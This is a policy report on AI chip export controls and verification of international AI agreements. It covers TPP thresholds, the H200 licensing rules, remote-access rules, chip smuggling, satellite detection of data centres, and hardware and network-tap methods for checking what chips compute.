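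The study turned these premises into two bounds. The lower bound was the speed below which control was hopeless, because the target countries could build such computers themselves or because too many were on sale. To set it, Goodman and colleagues looked at each machine's size, how many existed, how many dealers sold it and how easily an owner could add processors after buying it. To set the upper bound, they interviewed users and drew on a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, looking for the least demanding military applications that still needed a machine above the lower bound.

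In mid-1995, the lowest enforceable threshold was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Several weapons research tasks needed at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have been enforceable and would have covered both groups.

But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, export controls would stop being effective for the first group of applications within about two years and for the second soon afterwards. They suspected that by 2000 most military applications would run on machines whose export nobody could control.

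The study *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the changes that Clinton announced in October 1995, according to its listing at Georgia Tech. In a 1998 report, GAO, Congress's auditor, said the study had found control impractical below 7,000 Mtops. The administration chose that level for civilian buyers, but it was well above the study's own lower bound for 1995.

The numbers warranted caution because the work took only about three months and the data on military uses was poor. The study also warned that a single measure of speed left out how quickly computers exchange data, which matters for command systems. It recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, tested the same premises again near the end of the century. By then William Reinsch, the Commerce official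 in charge of export controls, was telling senators that rapid technological progress had undermined the controls "like it or not" (Reinsch 1998, *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*).

The framework is still useful for AI chips. They satisfy the third premise better than the computers of 1995 did, because far fewer companies can make them. The first premise is less certain, since running a trained model can require only a few chips.

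### The American rules on AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), American officials feared that China would use AI trained on these chips to improve weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance. When companies asked for longer notice, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

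The first version covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips with slower connections to China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, in case their companies resold chips to China, although it presumed it would approve most of those applications.

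Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the United States needed a way to control goods made abroad. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a foreign-made chip can need an American licence if it was made with American technology or equipment. The rules let Washington use a power that CoCom's members exercised together, without having to persuade those countries. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

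### How total processing performance works

American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits used to write each number. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work, so a chip usually handles fewer of them per second. Multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length roughly cancels this out. For example, Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations or 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, and both give a TPP of 2,368. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise double the speed by assuming that the chip can skip many zeros, but this doubling doesn't count under the rules.

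| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.8 | 5,286 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |

Since 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 1,600 for the densest chips, and a milder one starts at 2,400 for less dense ones. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of 2,368.

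The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200 at nine times more than the permitted maximum, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington puts it at almost ten times. These figures appear to be based on the 1,600 threshold rather than the 4,800 one. Both organisations favour tight controls, and the larger multiple helps their case.

The RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, exceeded the 2023 limit by 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*), so Nvidia made a slower version for China. The same problem arose in the 1980s and 1990s, when ordinary products became as fast as the machines that officials wanted to control.

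TPP also doesn't measure memory bandwidth, which often affects how fast a chip runs a model more than arithmetic does, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the H20 runs models 20 per cent faster than the banned H100, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 20 per cent higher than the H100's.

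Nvidia designed a chip that complied with the export rule but was still valuable to China, and sold it there. Under a treaty that counted only total processing performance (TPP), a state could likewise design valuable chips that stayed within the limit. Adding a second measure would help until designers found another property to improve.

### Licences for the H200

The US government has changed its policy on which chips China may buy several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences even for the H20, and in July it said it would grant them. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

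The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, sets the terms. A chip above 4,800 still needs a licence, but officials now decide case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly corrects the weakness that the H20 exposed. The exporter must also certify that:

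- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the sales will not delay any American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- the chips are not going to a prohibited military user or use;
- the buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment.

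The exporter must also list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The testing must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan pass through it on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

A treaty could copy the laboratory tests, which verify what a chip can do before it is exported, but no comparable measure verifies what happens to it afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls rely on officials being able to verify the end use, detect diversion through other countries and stop banned buyers from renting equivalent computing power, but do not give them the means to do so. The 2026 rules require less verification after export than the safeguards on some supercomputers did 30 years earlier.

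### Renting chips abroad

The 2023 American rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any company, anywhere, with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, because the Bureau of Industry and Security feared that such companies would train models in overseas data centres. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance reminding exporters of this requirement. But the rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres that somebody else owned, so a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia.

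A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets remote access to GPUs. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s.

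That is a low limit. A cluster of 760 H100s running at full speed for 30 days would perform about 2 × 10^24 16-bit operations. Leading models are trained on far larger clusters.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

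Customers could still try to spread their work across unconnected providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main difficulty with identity checks on cloud customers, since each provider sees only its own part of the work. Slow connections between the parts would hamper a training run, but would matter much less to a customer who only wanted to run a finished model.

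The rule shows that a government can at least write a legal limit on the use of computing power, not just on the sale of chips. It relies on what exporters and operators know about their customers, and those who misjudge a customer can lose their supply of chips. A treaty between rivals would need some other penalty, because one state could not cut off another that makes its own chips.

### China's restrictions on imports and minerals

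After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump's delegation claimed that China did not want many H200s. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

Chinese companies may have more use for the chips than their low orders suggest. Three days before Bessent spoke, Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in a single quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company had since stopped shipping them and did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Their combined TPP equals that of about 4 million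 H20s.

Beijing restricted imports of American chips to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies' need for computing power was growing. This suggests that access to the chips would be a weaker incentive to join an agreement than access to technology was in the nuclear and chemical treaties. But Beijing may have restricted the imports partly because Washington can stop the sales at any time. If so, a supply guaranteed by treaty would be a stronger incentive.

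China has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips, since 2023. It later added antimony, graphite and several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025 it announced much broader rules that, like the American ones, claimed authority over goods made abroad. The rules covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China planned to review supplies for advanced chips, and for AI with possible military uses, case by case.

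The dispute led to a limited bargain after Trump and Xi met in Busan that autumn. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China suspended the October rules and agreed to issue general licences for several minerals to American users and their suppliers. In exchange, the United States suspended until November 2026 a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies mostly owned by blacklisted ones.

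Each government gave up a restriction because the other did, which is closer to arms control than anything else in this record. But the deal limited their export controls rather than their computing power, and if anything it made it easier for both to build more.

### Smuggling

Some banned chips reach China anyway. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors alleged that others involved had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand. In November 2026, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that another firm was under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described a widening scandal that had divided Trump's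 cabinet.

Court cases show that smuggling happens but not how much, because the most successful smugglers are not prosecuted. The research group Epoch AI thought that tens of thousands of high-performance chips had probably reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put legal deliveries in 2024 at roughly a million Nvidia chips, most of them slowed down to comply with American rules.

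If those estimates are right, smuggling increased the number of Nvidia chips entering China by a few per cent, and their total computing power by more, because the smuggled chips were faster. That would be useful to a single laboratory but would not undo the controls. There might be less smuggling under a treaty, because the importing state would have agreed to help stop it, or more if that state was cheating.

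### Have the controls slowed China down?

The clearest evidence that export controls have had an effect is in hardware. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chips, one-fifth the number of Nvidia chips that China bought legally. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

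This does not mean that China has only 7 per cent of American computing power, because Chinese companies also own other data centres, hold imported chips and rent computing power abroad. Still, such a gap would be hard to explain if Huawei could make or buy as many advanced chips as it liked.

Chinese companies also appear to feel the shortage. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is accurate, renting overseas had been making up for much of what the chip rules denied. But the forecast assumes a total loss of access, and the new rule leaves small rentals legal.

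Chinese companies, however, appear to be finding substitutes for restricted chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This means that a growing part of China's AI industry can operate on chips that Washington does not license. It does not prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia everywhere, because serving users is easier to move to new hardware than training.

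The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between data centres. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap between laboratories could be larger.

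By a rough calculation, a lag of three months is surprisingly short. Barnett cites yearly efficiency gains of between 3-fold and 60-fold. At those rates, a laboratory with equally good methods but a tenth of its rival's computing power would need between seven months and about two years to reach its rival's current level. A three-month lag would mean that the rival had only 1.3 to 2.8 times as much computing power. So either the best Chinese laboratories have far more computing power for training than Horinger suggests, or they make up for the shortage in other ways, such as developing more efficient methods or training on the output of American models.

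Factors other than access to chips also matter. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, but Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American model available to download, about six months behind. American companies may put more effort into the models they don't release for download.

### What would have happened without controls

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips from 2022 on. Its chipmakers were already behind by then. The Netherlands had withheld the most advanced lithography machines since 2019, and Beijing had adopted a policy of technological self-reliance years before the chip rules. The controls may also have sped up the growth of China's own chip industry, a risk Sastry and colleagues pointed out.

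The controls were also never complete, because Chinese companies could stockpile chips, buy slower ones, smuggle faster ones and rent computing power abroad. Even if the controls had little effect, that would not prove that chips are unimportant or that tighter controls would fail. Removing the American rules might not bring China many more chips, since Beijing now restricts imports itself.

Forecasts are one way around the problem, but they depend on their assumptions. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no chips there and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four. These figures are a plausible measure of how much exports affect the supply of hardware, but they do not measure how much better American models would be as a result.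 The first figure also depends on a perfect blockade, which has never existed.

The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, and have probably delayed its laboratories by months rather than years. The stated purpose of the controls was to slow the Chinese armed forces, but there is no good evidence on whether they have done so. Military users could get priority for scarce chips, and many military applications need few chips.

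### Objections and the American reply

China argues that the United States is using security as an excuse to hold back a competitor. In December 2022 it challenged the chip rules at the World Trade Organization, and the United States replied that the organization should not judge national security issues. In its official explanations, the US Bureau of Industry and Security describes a "calibrated approach" limited to key technologies.

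The January 2026 rule makes that defence harder. Its conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cites a need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". A government could sincerely believe it needs this superiority for security, but China could hardly be expected to accept it as a neutral principle.

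Developing countries object that the rules treat them as suspects and leave them dependent on American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of access. Companies and friendly governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips there might end up in China.

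American companies can qualify for an exemption in those five countries. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one, as long as the exporter reports the sale. The likely justification is that the US government can more easily investigate and punish an American company. The exemption is reasonable for enforcement, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

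The American government replies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes and is only preventing buyers from getting around existing restrictions. American industry has a different objection. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but there is also a policy concern, because foreign governments cannot use chip export licences to restrict China if it no longer buys foreign chips.

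## What outsiders can see of chips and data centres

Export controls depend heavily on what sellers and buyers tell a government. Parties to a treaty would also want evidence they could gather without the other side's help, such as the satellite photographs the United States and the Soviet Union took of each other's missile sites.

Public evidence about computing hardware is good for very large data centres and poor for small ones. Much of it comes from Epoch AI, which has no power to inspect anything and relies mainly on public records and commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies also have secret satellites and informants, so they can probably find more.

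### Finding a data centre from outside

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, and then looks for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need a local permit for them, which may list their number and power.

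Sometimes a company reveals how many chips a site holds. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates the number in four steps:

1. Count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans, and convert the results into cooling capacity with a model built from the specifications of hundreds of products.
2. Subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment, which leaves the power available to the computers.
3. Infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.
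4. Divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server consume.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This test slightly favours the model, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same figures.

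Estimates from satellite images can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and first estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Reading the images takes skill that is hard to pass on, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read them.

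Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres has grown quickly. In late 2025 it covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the share at roughly 27 per cent, across more than 60 sites, by July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent at 86 sites in mid-September, and Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent by 3 December.

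The world's stock of chips also grew over that year, so the rise came from more searching. The early figure of 15 per cent therefore reflects how far the search had got more than how much hardware is impossible to see. The latest figure is also uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI has mostly left out sites that opened before 2024, so much of the remaining half is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody is hiding.

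Coverage is best in the United States, where permits are often online. In an analysis of AI investment, the Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures for China as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Researchers can still estimate a Chinese site's capacity without its owner's help. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia had up to 286 megawatts for AI computing.

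### Counting chips through company accounts

Another way to count chips is to start with sales. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten cited Epoch AI's estimate that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to unspecified Chinese companies and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

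These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100. One of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3. An inspector who counted physical chips would get a smaller number.

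"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI started with Nvidia's revenue and the company's statements that its largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre sales. It used analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, then adjusted the shares to fit each company's reported spending on equipment. It assigned the chips that Google and Amazon designed to those two companies.

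Most of the confidence intervals for sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel out, but even a 10 per cent error in the total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the world's largest data centre holds.

The approach works as well as it does because five American companies own over 70 per cent of AI computing power and publish their accounts. It would work much less well on a government that bought chips through secret budgets.

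Customs records provide a third count, by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. But China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, although trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

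### Three tasks and their breaking points

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips within the rules;
- making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

For each task, the "enforcement breaking point" is the size of facility below which the available methods stop working. This size matters because a dangerous capability may come to need less computing, which could let a violator use a smaller facility.

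They find no such point for chips already under monitoring. Inspectors monitor each chip separately, so a small site is no harder to check than a large one, although checking many small sites costs more. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut off.

New chips are also fairly manageable because so few factories make them. Theft in transit would become a more serious problem if a violator needed only a few chips. Secret factories might eventually become possible if simpler chips were good enough, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any such factory would be larger and easier to spot than the data centres inspectors would already be looking for.

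Outside observation fails first at finding undeclared chips, because small sites look like other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so the data centre would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

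A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load alone doesn't identify a data centre, because smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power used by a site with 100 H100s. A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation to get the electricity records.

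The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the software's limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Recognising data centres is also easier than searching a whole country for them. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, a search of 100,000 large buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms for somebody to check. This may partly explain why Epoch AI, which usually starts with a news report or a rumour, thinks it could be missing many sites of less than 100 megawatts. That figure is far above Clymer's limit.

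None of these figures account for deliberate concealment. If a state tried to hide data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It assumes that the control measures work as intended inside each country and does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That is an especially large assumption for chip tracking, because a government that wanted to cheat could falsify the records of its own factories.

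### What a site at the limit could compute

A site just too small for satellites to find could still do a lot of computing. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that speed, the site performs

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of site and other thresholds.

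| Number of H100s | Power (megawatts) | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 | Very large plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Similar to a hospital's | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

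Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Satellites alone could not enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because a site with 5,000 H100s could reach it in two months and would be too small to detect. They could probably help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since few violators would wait eight years to reach it.

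A limit of 10^26 FLOP is a borderline case. A 10,000-chip site would need about ten months to reach it at 16-bit precision, but only five at 8-bit, which runs twice as fast on an H100. Epoch AI believes that most leading models are now trained mainly at 8-bit precision. It lists the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same site would need four years to match that at 16-bit precision, or two at 8-bit.

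More efficient training would shorten these times. At Barnett's slowest rate of progress, a threefold gain each year, a dangerous capability that required 10^27 FLOP today would require about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years. A 10,000-chip site could perform that much computation in 11 months. At his fastest rate, a 60-fold gain each year, one year of progress would let the same site train the capability in seven weeks. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capability, until satellites could no longer help enforce it.

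Better chips have a similar effect, because they do more computing with the same electricity. By Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026, 10 megawatts of electricity for computers supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 2, but only about 8,000 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. If detection depends on cooling equipment, more computing will fit below the limit with each generation of chips.

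Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a violator could also split a large training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They therefore recommend relying more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on finding secret data centres, though they would do some of both.

If tracking worked, no new chips could reach hidden sites, so inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips when the agreement began. Any they missed would matter less each year to a treaty meant to keep rivals level, as the world's stock grew. A million H100-equivalents would have been about 5 per cent of that stock at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The missed chips would matter more to a treaty meant to stop anyone reaching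 a fixed level of capability, because each chip could achieve more as training became more efficient.

### Missing chips and unknown users

Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The true size is probably far smaller, because a chip can be missing from the records without being hidden. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies are probably the most important group of unlisted owners. One of them, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Government-backed projects, laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware make up much of the rest. Chips can also take weeks or months to go into service after delivery, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips.

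One example is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could have been smuggled to China, put in storage or installed somewhere that Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI counted them as possible smuggling but allowed that perhaps none had gone to China.

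The same study estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. If that is right, smuggling has weakened the export controls considerably. But the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and their sales. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are close enough to be somewhat reassuring, although both methods relied partly on the same reports.

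Even when outsiders know where chips are and who owns them, they often do not know who uses them. Cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. The estimates cover whole companies, so they cannot show whether a particular data centre is training a prohibited model or working for an army. An inspector would need the operator's records or access to the machines to find that out.

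## What engineering studies say about verifying use

Inspectors who know where a data centre is and how many chips it holds still have to find out what the chips are computing. In 2026 researchers tested several ways to do this, mostly on one chip at a time, and usually detected forbidden work even when they had disguised it. But there is no public record of a trial in a working AI data centre or between rival governments. The most informative methods are also the furthest from being ready for use.

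AI chips do two main kinds of work. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Several proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but allow most inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart.

### Shavit's proposal and its successors

Research on checking training runs largely starts with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model. The paper proposes a system in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

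To test the records, inspectors would take one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether they got the next saved version. They would do this on computers that both sides trusted, so the developer would not have to hand over the model. As of April 2026, this kind of proof had no working prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Baker and colleagues widened the idea in 2025 from training runs to any large use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips over several months. Their six layers of verification are:

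1. security functions built into the chips;
2. network taps that record the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Each of the six layers, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. But the layers are not fully independent, because the taps and the sensors both need secure computers to analyse the evidence, and a flaw in those computers could defeat both.

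### Security functions inside the chip

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the functions needed to verify use. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has a valid signature, and it can then use the key to sign a report of the code it has loaded. By comparing this report with the operator's declaration, a remote inspector could detect whether the operator ran a different program from the one declared, without seeing the model or the data.

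Nvidia designed these functions for computers that several cloud customers share. They do not protect a chip from an owner who takes it apart in a laboratory. In 2025 they also could not cover a job that ran on several chips at once, as all large training runs do. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would be able to.

A more ambitious idea is to build a meter into the chip. The chip would stop working after a set number of operations unless it received a new signed licence. In one design, 10,000 small blocks spread across the chip would each enforce the limit. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

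A meter would detect when an operator exceeded a limit on total computing, and would reveal little beyond that total. The licence is more contentious, because whoever issues it could shut down another country's chips. Some designers would therefore require several governments to approve each licence.

Progress on meters has been slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

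A determined state could probably extract the key from a single chip with specialised laboratory tools, but doing this to thousands of chips would be far too expensive. A back door inserted at the factory is a more serious threat because it would affect every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant.

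### Devices that record network traffic

Engineers could also put the monitoring equipment next to the chip. One proposal is a "guarantee processor", which would sit in a sealed case with an AI chip and check the instructions and data going in and out. Opening the case would erase the processor's secrets or disable the chip.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for a whole data centre instead. It would sit on the cables that connect the chips to the outside world and do three things:

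1. It overwrites the unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, since an operator could hide messages in either.
2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends the inspectors only the hashes.
3. The operator stores the original data. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

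The gateway would expose the results of undeclared work as they left the site. It would not stop the work, and it would fail if the operator could send data out another way, such as through a hidden radio.

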